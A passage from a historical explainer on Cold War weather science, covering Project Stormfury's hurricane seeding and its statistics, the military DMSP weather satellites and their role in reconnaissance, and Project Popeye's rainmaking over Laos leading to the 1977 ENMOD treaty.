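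A wider eyewall means weaker winds for the same reason that a skater slows down by stretching out her arms. Air spiralling inwards speeds up as it nears the centre. If it kept all its angular momentum, its speed would double each time its distance from the centre halved, ignoring the Earth's own rotation. Suppose the eyewall winds blow at 50 metres a second, 30 km from the centre. In a new eyewall at 40 km they would reach

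$$v = 50 \times \frac{30}{40} = 37.5\ \text{m/s}$$

which is 25 percent slower. Friction with the sea removes some of the angular momentum on the way in, so real winds depend less strongly on distance. If speed varies with the square root of distance instead, the new winds blow at 43 metres a second, a drop of 13 percent. Rosenthal's model gave about 15 percent.

In *The Hurricane Modification Project* (1970), Cecil Gentry, then the director of Stormfury, put the average yearly damage from hurricanes in the United States at $432 million in the 1960s. He calculated that if ten years of research made it possible to cut the damage from one storm like Betsy or Camille by a tenth, the country would get back ten times its investment. Each of those storms had caused more than $1.4 billion in damage, so his figures imply that the research would cost about $14 million. The calculation assumes that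 the research would succeed.

### Which storms they could seed

After Savannah, nobody wanted to seed a hurricane that might soon reach land. By 1969 the project could seed a hurricane only if its centre had no more than a 10 percent chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated coast in the next 24 hours. The project also gave a scientific reason for avoiding land, which changes a hurricane's structure enough to hide any effect of the seeding.

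Few hurricanes qualified under the rule. The annual report counted 34 eligible hurricanes between August and October in the years 1954 to 1969, about two a year, with none in 1967 or 1968.

It also failed to protect the project from blame. In 1965 its crews planned to seed Hurricane Betsy, but cancelled when the storm turned towards land. Spectrum News 13 (2021) reports that the press did not hear of the cancellation and reported attempts to modify the storm. Betsy then hit the Bahamas, Florida and the Gulf Coast, and many people thought seeding had made it stronger. Project officials needed several months to convince the public that they had never seeded it.

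### Eight days of seeding

From 1961 to 1971 crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days.

| Date | Hurricane | Change in strongest wind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 1961 | Esther | −10% | One seeding of the eyewall |
| 17 September 1961 | Esther | None | Most of the silver iodide fell into the clear air of the eye |
| 23 August 1963 | Beulah | None | The silver iodide missed the tall clouds |
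| 24 August 1963 | Beulah | −14% | One seeding of the eyewall |
| 18 August 1969 | Debbie | −31% | Five seedings, two hours apart |
| 20 August 1969 | Debbie | −15% | Five seedings, two hours apart |
| 26 September 1971 | Ginger | No clear effect | Seeding of outer rain clouds only |
| 28 September 1971 | Ginger | No clear effect | Seeding of outer rain clouds only |

Hurricane Debbie was the main test. Joanne Simpson, a cloud physicist who had started out teaching Rossby's wartime cadets, had directed the project in 1965 and 1966 and led the design of an experiment with repeated seedings. On 18 August 1969 Debbie was about 750 miles from the project's base in Puerto Rico. Five Navy jets crossed the eye in turn at 33,000 feet, and each dropped 208 flares along a line running outwards from the eyewall. Each flare held about 120 grams of silver iodide, or about 125 kilograms in total. Two propeller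 aircraft took turns crossing the storm at 12,000 feet to measure the wind.

The strongest wind at that height fell from 113 miles an hour before the first seeding to 78 five hours after the last. Debbie regained strength on 19 August, when crews did not seed it. They seeded it again on 20 August, and the strongest wind fell from 114 miles an hour to 97.

Hurricane Ginger, two years later, was a sprawling old storm with a poorly defined centre, so the project seeded its outer bands of cloud. On the second day the crews used 600 flares and noticed only a temporary brightening on the radar. The team suggested that it had overseeded the clouds. *Project Stormfury* (Weickmann, 1978), a critique from another government laboratory, rejected this explanation because the aim was to release heat by freezing water, and too much silver iodide would freeze all of it.

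The project attributed every failure to bad aim or an unsuitable storm. Some of these explanations were surely right, since silver iodide has no effect when dropped into clear air, but nobody looked as hard for reasons to discount the successes.

### What so few cases could show

Gentry accepted that Debbie might have weakened by itself. He had checked 502 periods of similar length in other storms and found that the central pressure had risen as fast as it did on 18 August in only 9 percent of them. That sounds like good evidence, but by then crews had seeded hurricanes on six days. If seeding did nothing, the chance of seeing such a rise on at least one of them would still be

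$$1 - 0.91^6 \approx 0.43$$

A fairer test would have compared seeded days with similar unseeded ones. Robert Sheets, of the Miami laboratory, estimated that a hurricane's strongest wind typically changes by about 12 percent over 12 hours, up or down (the standard deviation). With $n$ seeded days and $n$ unseeded ones, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is

$$12\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

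Comparing two seeded days with two unseeded days gives an uncertainty of 12 percent, almost as large as a 15 percent effect. With ten of each, the uncertainty falls to 5.4 percent, and a real 15 percent effect would be detectable about four times in five. Stormfury seeded hurricanes on eight days in 11 seasons. At that rate, finding 20 suitable days would have taken about 27 years.

Choosing the seeding days at random would also have stopped the crews from favouring storms that were about to weaken. *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* objects that flying half the missions without seeding was an expensive way to get "randomized results", and recommends weighing the evidence against the cost of getting more. Sheets tried something similar, comparing the hypothesis that winds change by zero on average with the hypothesis that seeding lowers them by 10 percent on average. Debbie's two results were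 about 11 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so someone who had given seeding a 10 percent chance of working should now give it 56 percent.

This depends almost entirely on the assumption that the winds of unseeded hurricanes do not change on average. Sheets based that figure on hurricanes of every age, including young ones that were still growing, whereas the crews seeded mature hurricanes with strong winds. If mature storms usually lose 10 percent of their wind speed over half a day without seeding, the two hypotheses predict the same change and Debbie's results support neither. In 1970 nobody knew the right figure for mature storms.

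In February 1970 the project's five-man advisory panel, which included Edward Lorenz, called the results from Hurricane Debbie encouraging but said that further analysis probably could not prove that seeding had weakened the storm. The panel warned against starting routine seeding and asked for unseeded hurricanes to be observed just as closely.

### Ice in the clouds

The panel's top priority was to measure how much supercooled water hurricanes contain. Seeding depended on this water, yet nobody had measured it in a seeded storm. One aircraft was supposed to measure it in Debbie at 22,000 feet, but an engine supercharger failed and the plane had to stay at 12,000 feet, where the water was not supercooled.

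Weickmann argued that there could not be much supercooled water. Air in Debbie's eyewall rose at no more than 6 or 7 metres a second, slowly enough for most of the water to fall out as rain before it reached the freezing level. Radar in several hurricanes also showed a bright band, a layer of strong echoes where falling snow melts, which meant the clouds above were already full of natural ice. He cited a calculation that seeding would add at most 2 percent to the heat the storm released as its vapour condensed, an amount the storm would supply on its own in 31 seconds.

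He also thought it inconceivable that Debbie's winds should drop five hours after the last seeding. This argument was weaker, because Gentry had reported that the winds began to fall soon after the second seeding. Weickmann did accept one effect, in Esther, where part of the radar echo downwind of the seeding vanished within an hour, as it might if droplets had turned to ice, but this did not show that the hurricane had weakened.

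From 1977, crews flew NOAA's two new research aircraft, P-3 turboprops, through unseeded hurricanes and found plenty of ice and very little supercooled water. They also saw intense hurricanes replace their eyewalls without seeding, in the same sequence that Stormfury's scientists had predicted for seeded storms. A second ring of thunderstorms forms around the first and cuts off its supply of moist air, and the inner ring dies. The strongest winds weaken, then recover as the outer ring contracts.

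In 1985 Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues at NOAA's hurricane laboratory, including Rosenthal, whose model had helped to justify the project, reviewed all of it. According to NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article*, they found that the lack of supercooled water and the frequency of natural eyewall replacement cast doubt on the apparent successes.

Debbie fits this account well. On 20 August it had two eyewalls, about 12 and 23 miles from the centre. Gentry had counted the order in which the winds fell as evidence for seeding. The inner winds began to fall after the second run, and the outer winds only after the fifth, which was the only run outside the outer ring. A natural replacement would also weaken the inner winds first. NOAA now says that the reductions were "undoubtedly" due to natural cycles, which is very likely true of Debbie on 20 August. Esther and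 Beulah were less closely observed, but hurricane winds vary by 12 percent in half a day, so ordinary variation can explain their falls of 10 and 14 percent.

### Why it lasted and what it left

Stormfury survived partly because it seldom had a suitable hurricane to test, which left open the question of whether seeding worked, and because the possible savings were huge compared with the cost. Hurricane Debbie also brought worldwide publicity, and reporters telephoned the base from as far away as London and Honolulu. The project planned more work for 1970, and its staff calculated that crews based on Guam and Okinawa could seed five or six Pacific typhoons each autumn. China and Japan objected, and the project never moved to the Pacific.

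After Hurricane Ginger, a shortage of storms and the wait for new aircraft stopped hurricane seeding. NOAA kept the Stormfury name for another dozen years but mostly seeded ordinary clouds in Florida. The Florida experiment was meant to demonstrate the benefits of seeding, but its second stage was inconclusive.

The P-3s were the programme's most useful result. They later carried Doppler radar into hurricanes, and NOAA was still flying them in 2025. The project also flew through unseeded storms for comparison, and forecasters learned from those flights that an intense hurricane can weaken for a day and then strengthen again with a larger area of strong wind. The project also paid for early computer models of hurricanes. These gains came from studying how hurricanes work, and the scientists might have made them sooner if seeding had not taken up so many of the flights.

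### Weather modification in 2025 and 2026

No government agency in the United States seeds hurricanes now. NOAA recommends building codes, preparation and better forecasts instead. Seeding for rain and snow continues, mainly in the western states. The best evidence that it works comes from winter clouds over mountains. In Idaho in 2017, radar showed lines of snow that matched the paths of the seeding aircraft. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in December 2024 that estimates of the extra rain or snow ranged from nothing to 20 percent.

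A 1971 federal law requires anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States to report it to the Commerce Department, but lets the states decide whether to allow it. An international treaty bans hostile uses. Several western states license or pay for seeding, while Tennessee banned it in 2024. Florida, where Stormfury had its headquarters, made it a felony in 2025.

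## Weather satellites and photographic reconnaissance

Photographing the Soviet Union from space required clear skies. CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, began returning pictures in 1960. Each satellite carried a limited load of film, which it dropped back to Earth in capsules, and film exposed over an overcast target was wasted. Hall (2001), in *A History of the Military Polar Orbiting Meteorological Satellite Program*, estimates that without weather forecasts only 38 to 40 percent of the pictures would have been free of cloud. Hall was the historian of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the spy satellites. Its planners needed to know a few hours ahead which parts of the Soviet Union would be clear.

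### From a RAND study to TIROS

In April 1951, six years before the first satellite launch, Stanley Greenfield and William Kellogg finished a classified RAND report, *Inquiry into the Feasibility of Weather Reconnaissance from a Satellite Vehicle*. According to The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, they studied whether a television camera in orbit could observe anything that would help with weather reconnaissance, particularly in wartime, and did not try to design a satellite.

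The usefulness of a weather satellite was not obvious, because it could do little except photograph clouds. Forecasters in 1951 worked from pressure, wind and temperature, and had little use for cloud pictures. The computer models of that decade needed the heights of pressure surfaces, which photographs could not supply. Planning reconnaissance photography was a simpler problem, since it mainly required knowing where the clouds were. RAND also studied a satellite that would televise both the ground and the weather. Lipp, Salter and Wehner described it in detail in *Utility of a Satellite Vehicle for Reconnaissance* (1951).

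The first weather satellite came out of an Air Force competition to build a spy satellite, which the electronics company RCA lost to Lockheed in 1956. RCA then sold the idea of a television weather satellite to the Army Signal Corps, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) helped pay for the work. The Space Review describes how the early design, called Janus, was so narrow that it would have tumbled in orbit, as the first American satellite did in 1958. A more powerful rocket allowed RCA's engineers to make it a wide disc instead. The White House then ordered ARPA to hand the project to NASA, the new civilian space agency, which also took over several Signal Corps staff. The satellite became TIROS, the Television Infrared Observation Satellite.

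NASA launched TIROS 1 on 1 April 1960. It worked for 78 days and returned about 19,000 usable television pictures of clouds. Its main weakness was that its cameras faced the Earth for only part of each orbit, often at a slant. The satellite's spin kept its axis pointing in a fixed direction in space, and the cameras looked out along that axis.

Air Force scientists had prepared for these pictures. In the late 1950s the Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD), which funded much university meteorology, ran Project Satellite Cloud Photo to find out what forecasters could learn from televised images and how to analyse them. Liebowitz recounts that John Conover, a GRD scientist, obtained realistic samples by putting a camera on a ballistic missile launched from Florida. The camera capsule separated at high altitude, photographed the clouds from the angle a satellite would have, and parachuted into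 the Atlantic, where a crew recovered the film. When TIROS 1 began transmitting, staff from GRD and the Air Force's weather service drew the first analysis of cloud cover from satellite images and sent it to forecasters.

### The secret weather satellite

In April 1961 a government study put NASA in charge of developing a single weather satellite system for civilian and military users. Joseph Charyk, who headed the NRO, did not think the system would help him. It was at least two or three years away, and it was supposed to support international exchanges of weather data, which did not suit a secret programme. That June he asked for four small satellites of his own as a stopgap. The Defense Department approved a plan that allowed ten months to the first launch, and Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Haig, a meteorologist and electrical engineer, took charge. He had orders to cancel the project if it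 looked like the first launch would be late or the project would go over budget.

RCA built the first version of the satellite for what became the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). It weighed about 100 pounds and rolled along its orbit like a wheel, with a camera on the rim that pointed straight down once per turn. To hold the axis at the right angle, controllers ran a current through a wire loop around the satellite, and the loop pushed against the Earth's magnetic field.

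The satellite flew 830 km up, in an orbit that passed close to both poles and was sun-synchronous, meaning that it crossed each latitude at the same local time every day. One orbit took about 101 minutes, during which the Earth turned beneath it. At latitude $\varphi$, each track therefore lay west of the previous one by

$$d = 40{,}000 \times \frac{101}{1440} \times \cos\varphi \approx 2{,}800\cos\varphi \ \text{km}$$

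where 40,000 km is the Earth's circumference and 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Each picture covered a square about 1,480 km across. At the equator the pictures covered about 53 percent of the ground each day. At 60 degrees north the tracks were only 1,400 km apart, so the pictures overlapped and left no gaps. Hall's figures are 55 and 100 percent. At the latitude of Moscow the formula gives about 95 percent, so the camera suited the Soviet Union much better than it suited the tropics.

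The first launch failed in May 1962. The second, on 23 August, succeeded, and the satellite photographed the Soviet Union at noon each day. In October its pictures of the Caribbean helped the Air Force plan reconnaissance flights during the Cuban missile crisis. Of the next three launches, on a small rocket that NASA procured, one reached a poor orbit and two failed. Haig switched to Thor missiles, which had recently returned from bases in England.

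### How the forecasts guided the cameras

From 1965 the programme normally kept two satellites in orbit. One passed over the Soviet Union at about 7 a.m. local time and the other at about 11 a.m. Both sent pictures to the Air Force's forecasting centre near Omaha, next to the headquarters of the bomber force. Forecasters there estimated the chance of clear sky over each target and sent the estimates to an operations centre in the Pentagon, whose staff programmed the cameras on the spy satellites that followed. The late-morning pictures showed how accurate the forecasts had been.

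Hall reports that even with this help, only 50 to 60 percent of CORONA's photographs were free of cloud in 1963 and 1964. Compared with 38 to 40 percent, that is still about 40 percent more clear pictures from the same film. The early result probably understates what the method could do, since no weather satellite was doing the job properly for eight months of that period. The forecasters had also failed to allow for the camera's angle, and the sides of clouds block more of a slanted view than of one straight down. From 1966 the intelligence agencies identified targets by a standard grid of cells, each 12 by 18 nautical miles, so that everyone was forecasting for the same piece of ground. Hall says the share of clear pictures was high by the late 1970s but gives no exact figure.

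Some civilian scientists contributed to the programme despite its secrecy. David Johnson, who managed TIROS work at the Weather Bureau and was one of the few people there cleared to know about the programme, passed on their experiments. One was a six-ounce instrument by Vernor Suomi of the University of Wisconsin for measuring the heat that clouds radiate, which scientists could use to work out the Earth's heat balance.

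### Southeast Asia and the disclosure of 1973

In September 1964 Radio Hanoi stopped broadcasting local weather observations. When American air strikes on North Vietnam began in February 1965, the Air Force's forecasters in Saigon could not meet the demand for information. On 18 March the Air Force launched a satellite that it could programme to cover the region, and a new ground station at Saigon's airport received its pictures directly. Military users had cloud maps of North Vietnam and its surroundings within 30 minutes, so commanders could cancel a raid or send it to another target. By October the services had cancelled their routine daily weather flights there.

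So many people used the pictures that the secret was hard to keep, and a trade magazine mentioned the programme in early 1969. In December 1972 the Air Force began sending the data routinely to NOAA. In March 1973 John McLucas, Under Secretary of the Air Force, announced the programme at a press conference. He was also director of the NRO, but that was secret. The satellites' work for the NRO stayed classified for much longer, and Hall's account of its early years became public only in 2000.

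### What reconnaissance wanted and what forecasters wanted

The secret programme had two sets of users, and its design shows the influence of both.

| Design choice | Who wanted it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the Soviet Union in the morning | Reconnaissance planners | To find clear areas shortly before the spy satellites arrived |
| Camera pointing straight down | Reconnaissance planners | TIROS gave slanted and irregular views |
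| Pictures stored on tape | Reconnaissance planners | The satellite could transmit only when it was over a friendly station |
| Direct transmission to local stations | Forces in the field | Raids could not wait for pictures to arrive from Omaha |
| A strip about 2,780 km wide, from 1966 | Field forecasters | They needed a picture every day, even in the tropics |
| Detail finer than 1 km, from 1970 | Field forecasters | The first satellites showed nothing smaller than about 6 km |

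The wider strip was almost exactly as wide as the distance between tracks at the equator, so it closed the gaps that had not mattered much over the Soviet Union.

Forecasters had the most influence on Block 5, a version first launched in 1970. Captain Richard Geer and Major James Blankenship, an Air Force meteorologist with a doctorate in atmospheric chemistry, visited forecasters at work and then looked for instruments to suit them. Blankenship told each group of users that the satellite had been designed entirely for them. He and Geer replaced the television camera with a telescope that swept from side to side as the satellite moved forward, producing one continuous strip. The images matched the scale of the Air Force's standard weather charts. They recorded the fraction of light that a scene reflected rather than its brightness, so a cloud looked much the same in sunlight and moonlight.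 The satellite could also photograph city lights at night, which geographers later used to estimate population.

### Civilian copies and a failed merger

NASA's advanced satellite, Nimbus, was late and expensive, so the Department of Commerce, the Weather Bureau's parent, pressed NASA to copy the military's rolling satellite instead. The first copy flew as TIROS 9 in January 1965, and nine operational ones followed between 1966 and 1969. Hall calls the military programme a revolution achieved at less than half the cost of the civilian equivalent. This comparison overstates the military's advantage, since Haig's satellite had one main job and Nimbus was meant to serve everybody. Still, the civilian copies are good evidence that the military design worked.

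In 1972 the White House budget office asked whether one weather satellite programme could serve both civilian and military users. A study group concluded that a single system run by the Air Force would be cheapest. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, rejected the plan because he thought it would break the law separating civilian from military space work. The State Department feared trouble abroad, and The Space Review notes that NOAA shared its data with foreign governments. Under a 1974 compromise, the civilian and military programmes stayed separate but used versions of the same military spacecraft.

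That spacecraft had to point its main instrument to within a hundredth of a degree, which made it heavier and more expensive and delayed it. In August 1980 the last working DMSP satellite failed, and the military relied mainly on NOAA's satellites until December 1982. These crossed the Soviet Union at about 12:30 and 8:30 a.m., times that suited NOAA's forecasting models better than the spy satellites' schedule. Years of accumulated cloud statistics partly compensated for the poor timing. After that, the Air Force could no longer claim that civilian satellites were entirely inadequate.

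In May 1994 President Clinton ordered the merger of the military and civilian weather satellite programmes. NOAA would operate the joint satellites, the Defense Department would buy and launch them, and NASA would contribute. In 2001 Hall doubted that the merger would work, because military projects meant to suit everybody had usually cost more and done less than promised. The White House ended the joint programme in February 2010, when its estimated cost had roughly doubled to about $14 billion and the first launch was years late. It blamed the difficulty of running one programme through three agencies with different aims and purchasing rules. NOAA and NASA went on to build their own satellites, but the Pentagon's replacement was cancelled within two years, so the Pentagon had to keep flying DMSP.

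### The microwave data

By 2025 DMSP's most valuable product for civilians came from a microwave instrument on three of its satellites. Microwaves pass through cloud, so they can reveal the rings of thunderstorms under a hurricane's cloud tops, which hide its centre. The data reached NOAA through the Navy's forecasting centre in Monterey, which dated from the break-up of the joint forecasting unit in 1958.

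In late June 2025 NOAA announced that data from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) would stop within days. NASA asked for more time, according to NewsNation's *NOAA to discontinue some weather data, but delays cutoff*, and NOAA set a new deadline of 31 July in *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025). The Navy told Good Morning America (2025) that DMSP no longer met its requirements for modern information technology.

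Hurricane forecasters objected. Mediaite's *Meteorologists Sound The Alarm On Trump Admin Cutting Key Forecasting Tool* reported that James Franklin, a former senior official at the National Hurricane Center, predicted forecasters would be slower to notice storms strengthening. NOAA replied that DMSP was one dataset among many, and listed other satellites. Some of those stay over one place and provide frequent pictures, but mostly of cloud tops. Other microwave sensors in polar orbits are a better comparison. Without the three DMSP satellites, forecasters would still have had microwave images, but they would have waited longer for each one, and a hurricane can strengthen greatly within a day.

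The prediction was not tested that season, because on 30 July the Navy agreed to keep sharing the data until the sensors failed or the programme ended in September 2026. Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025) reported that government partners had asked officials to reconsider. The Space Force, which now owns DMSP, already had a successor for the microwave work, a satellite launched in 2024 and put into service in April 2025. MeriTalk reported that the Space Force expected to launch a second type of satellite, for photographing clouds, in 2026 and to receive its data from 2027.

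Sea-ice researchers had a different worry, because they need measurements that are comparable over decades. Ice emits more microwave energy than open water, so a satellite can map it through cloud and in the polar night. The continuous record began in 1978 with a NASA satellite and had depended on DMSP since 1987. A new sensor can introduce a false change into the record because it measures differently. When the National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) in Colorado turned to a Japanese instrument, it therefore reduced the instrument's finer detail to match the older data. Its collection includes the Japanese measurements from 2023 onwards, which overlap with the DMSP data.

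In mid-September 2026 NSIDC still expected the DMSP instruments' mission to end that month, and the planned end date has now passed. The sea-ice record has continued without depending on them. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) reports that scientists began using the Japanese satellite in 2025, and that Arctic ice reached its smallest extent of the year, 4.6 million square kilometres, on 12 September.

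## Weather as a weapon and the growth of environmental concern

The Air Force photographed the weather over Vietnam by satellite and also tried to change it. From 1967 to 1972 its crews seeded monsoon clouds over Laos and its neighbours, hoping to turn North Vietnam's supply roads to mud. Historians know of no other sustained American attempt to use the weather as a weapon. Military advisers had discussed far more ambitious schemes, such as sending tidal waves at enemy coasts, but nobody could carry them out.

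### What the planners considered

After a 1960 earthquake off Chile sent waves across the Pacific, Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and some colleagues wondered whether nuclear explosions on undersea faults could send similar waves against Soviet coastal cities. The Ecologist's *What greens can learn from Dr. Strangelove*, a review of a history by Jacob Darwin Hamblin, adds that senior NATO planners backed efforts to turn the oceans, the ice caps and even the Earth's magnetic field into weapons.

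In *Ecological Militarism*, Denton attributes to John von Neumann a plan to darken the ice of Greenland and Antarctica so that it would absorb more sunlight and melt, flooding hostile coasts. Her view that he had not grasped that the effects would be global is probably unfair. In a 1955 essay for *Fortune*, von Neumann described colouring ice as something technology might soon allow, and warned that changing the climate would tie every nation's affairs to every other's.

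Gordon MacDonald, a University of California geophysicist and member of President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, wrote the most detailed public survey, *How to Wreck the Environment*. It appeared in 1968 in a book about future weapons, and All Our Yesterdays notes that New Scientist had printed a shorter version that April. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974) reprints the full essay.

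MacDonald noted that a moderate Atlantic hurricane may draw more than 1,000 megatons of energy from the sea, too much for anyone to control it by force. An attacker would instead have to find an instability, where a small push can release energy stored in nature. One example is supercooled cloud water, which seeding exploits. He acknowledged that people could do little with other instabilities.

| Scheme | How it would work | Position in 1968, by MacDonald's account |
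|---|---|---|
| Clearing fog | Seed supercooled fog over airfields | Already in use, but nobody could clear warm fog |
| Causing drought | Seed clouds upwind for years, so the rain falls before reaching the enemy | Early analysis found no effect 200 to 300 miles downwind |
| Steering hurricanes | Seed the storm and spread a thin film on the sea to cut its supply of heat | Scientists lacked the data even to run experiments |
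| Opening a hole in the ozone layer | Destroy ozone above a target, letting in harmful ultraviolet light | Speculation |
| Sliding Antarctic ice into the sea | Melt the base of the ice sheet with nuclear explosions | Depended on an unproven theory of the ice ages |
| Triggering earthquakes | Set off small faults in sequence to release a large one | Nobody could map the strain in the rocks well enough |

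He also overestimated how much ice the Antarctic scheme would melt. He calculated that one megaton would melt about 100 million tons, but the correct figure is about 12.5 million tonnes, because a megaton is 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules and melting a kilogram of ice takes 334,000 joules. Under the whole ice sheet, 100 megatons would produce a film of water about a tenth of a millimetre thick, rather than the millimetre he expected.

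MacDonald doubted that such weapons would appeal to anyone in open war, because armies already had better ways to destroy things. He worried about their use in secret, because storms and droughts also happen naturally, and a country could weaken a rival for years while everyone blamed bad luck.

Planners also considered attacking harvests. Pierre St. Amand, whose Navy group had made the flares for Project Stormfury, told the Senate in 1974 that heavy rain at planting time followed by drought might ruin a large country's crop, but that nobody could yet do this. Plant disease was a much more practical weapon. The United States had stockpiled spores of the fungus that causes wheat stem rust until President Nixon ended the biological weapons programme in 1969.

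### Rain on the Ho Chi Minh trail

North Vietnam sent men and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of mostly unpaved roads through Laos. The summer monsoon made these roads nearly impassable every year. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed to lengthen the wet season by seeding clouds at its beginning and end. The proposal became Project Popeye, which was meant to soften road surfaces, start landslides and wash out river crossings.

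Staff from St. Amand's laboratory at China Lake, California, supervised a trial over Laos that October. They made 56 seedings and reported that more than 85 percent of the clouds reacted favourably. According to The VVA Veteran, the State Department approved the project on condition that it stop if it became legally or politically controversial, and the Pentagon took this as an attempt to kill it. General Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the go-ahead in February 1967, and regular flights began on 20 March.

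Three WC-130 weather aircraft and two RF-4C reconnaissance jets flew the seeding missions from Thailand alongside their ordinary work. By the last mission, on 5 July 1972, crews had flown 2,602 sorties and dropped 47,409 cartridges of silver or lead iodide, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. Most of the cartridges fell over Laos. Crews dropped 1,115 over North Vietnam before President Johnson halted the bombing there on 1 November 1968, and they also seeded clouds over parts of South Vietnam and Cambodia.

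Military planners also hoped that rainmaking could win the United States new allies. In Project Gromet, American crews seeded clouds over India, with the Indian government's permission, to relieve a drought. The drought ended, but Denton recounts that by 1972 officials conceded they could not tell whether seeding had made a difference.

### Why nobody could verify the extra rain

The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Popeye had raised rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas. It had few rain gauges, so it assumed that seeding worked and calculated the figure from the number of cartridges dropped and the properties of the air. The estimate was therefore not evidence that seeding had increased rainfall.

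The crews' reports were little better as evidence. Pilots looked for clouds that were already growing, then judged whether each one had grown after seeding, though many would have grown anyway. In the areas that mattered most, crews could usually seed every suitable cloud, which left no similar unseeded clouds for comparison. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, who briefed the senators, also said that rainfall naturally varied more from year to year than seeding could change it.

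He offered June 1971 as an illustration. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the weekly figures:

| Dates in June 1971 | Cartridges dropped | Judged successful | Road sections near seeded clouds | Sections with confirmed water damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 241 | 195 | 55 | 13 |
| 9–15 | 240 | 223 | 80 | 5 |
| 16–22 | 542 | 497 | 101 | 25 |
| 23–30 | 368 | 360 | 93 | 3 |

Crews called 92 percent of the cartridges successful, but reconnaissance found damage on only 46 of the 329 road sections. The week of heaviest seeding brought the most damage, but the first week had more damage per cartridge, and a typhoon was bringing heavy rain at the time. In the last week, crews judged nearly every cartridge successful, but only three sections suffered damage.

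Soyster also reported that sensors in eastern Laos had detected more than 9,000 trucks and other carriers a week in early April and fewer than 900 by the end of June. The monsoon arrives between those dates and would have cut traffic sharply without any seeding, so the drop is almost no evidence that seeding worked.

He called the results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, did not think anyone on the ground would notice the difference where 21 inches of rain fell and seeding added perhaps two.

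### How the secret came out

The columnist Jack Anderson first mentioned rainmaking along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in 1971. The Texas Observer (1972) describes the reports that followed, including one in April 1972 by Science for Vietnam, a Chicago group. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* explains that the group had found a reference to rainmaking over Laos in the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war.

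That month senators questioned the Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, who replied that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam". Crews had seeded clouds there in 1967 and 1968, before he took office, and the programme over Laos was still running. In January 1974 he wrote to the committee's chairman that he had only just learnt about the earlier flights over North Vietnam. The Pentagon at first refused to let the committee publish the letter.

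On 3 July 1972 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had begun the rainmaking experiments in 1963 and still controlled them after the Air Force joined in. Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman* notes that he also described objections from State Department officials, who thought the programme would be illegal if it caused unusual suffering or disproportionate damage. Pentagon officials told the Senate in 1974 that the CIA had no part in their operation. But CIA's *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia* (1967), a note since released, confirms that the agency ran its own rainmaking and "mud-making" experiments, and that a road once slid into a valley. The note supports Hersh's claim that the CIA was involved, but doesn't show that it ran the Air Force's flights.

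The last Popeye mission took off two days after his article. Soyster gave no reason for the date.

Senator Claiborne Pell held a secret hearing on the flights on 20 March 1974 and published the transcript that May. About 1,400 people had been cleared to know about Popeye, but Doolin was not, and he learnt of it from Anderson's column. The Pentagon had also refused to tell a government panel studying weather modification policy about it. When Pell asked why the secrecy had been so strict, the officials could only guess that the reason was the political sensitivity of operations in Laos.

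### The 1977 treaty

In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for Pell's resolution calling for a treaty against environmental warfare. His draft treaty covered the use of any change to weather, climate, oceans or earthquake faults as a weapon, however small the change, and research towards such weapons.

St. Amand objected that mud was kinder than napalm, and that the draft treaty might stop a commander from clearing fog so that his pilots could land. He also doubted that anyone could detect a breach, since no one could tell whether a storm had been seeded. MacDonald thought that instruments could pick up traces of silver as far as 100 kilometres away, and that only major violations needed to be detected. His strongest argument was that governments might stop sharing weather observations across borders, a century-old practice that weather services relied on for ordinary forecasting, if they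 suspected one another of preparing to use the weather as a weapon.

The lawyer Howard Taubenfeld thought the larger danger was that a country improving its own climate in peacetime could ruin its neighbour's, which the draft did not forbid. He suggested allowing small battlefield uses and banning large-scale changes, but feared that people would then consider the problem solved.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1974 to discuss environmental warfare, and the resulting Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) opened for signature in May 1977. Its members promise not to use environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to destroy, damage or injure another member state. The effects need to meet only one of these three criteria. The negotiators agreed that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant months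 or about a season, and "severe" meant serious harm to human life, natural resources or economic assets.

It isn't clear that this would have ruled out Popeye. Soyster said that continuous seeding in ideal conditions could affect an area about 20 miles across, or some 800 square kilometres, which is probably widespread. But the effect of a seeding usually lasted half an hour. A lawyer would also have to show that the rain was a means of damage, which is easier if it caused a landslide than if it made a road muddy.

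The treaty allows peaceful uses, including seeding for rain, and ECOLEX's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* notes that members promise to help one another exchange information about these uses. It also allows military research, which Pell's draft would have banned. It applies only to deliberate manipulation, so it does not cover warming from coal and oil.

According to the treaty page of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, ENMOD came into force on 5 October 1978 and now has 78 members. Of the 48 states that signed, 16 have never ratified. The United States, Russia, Britain and China are members, but France and most of the world's other countries are not. The ban covers only attacks on other members, so it does not protect these countries.

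### Hamblin's argument

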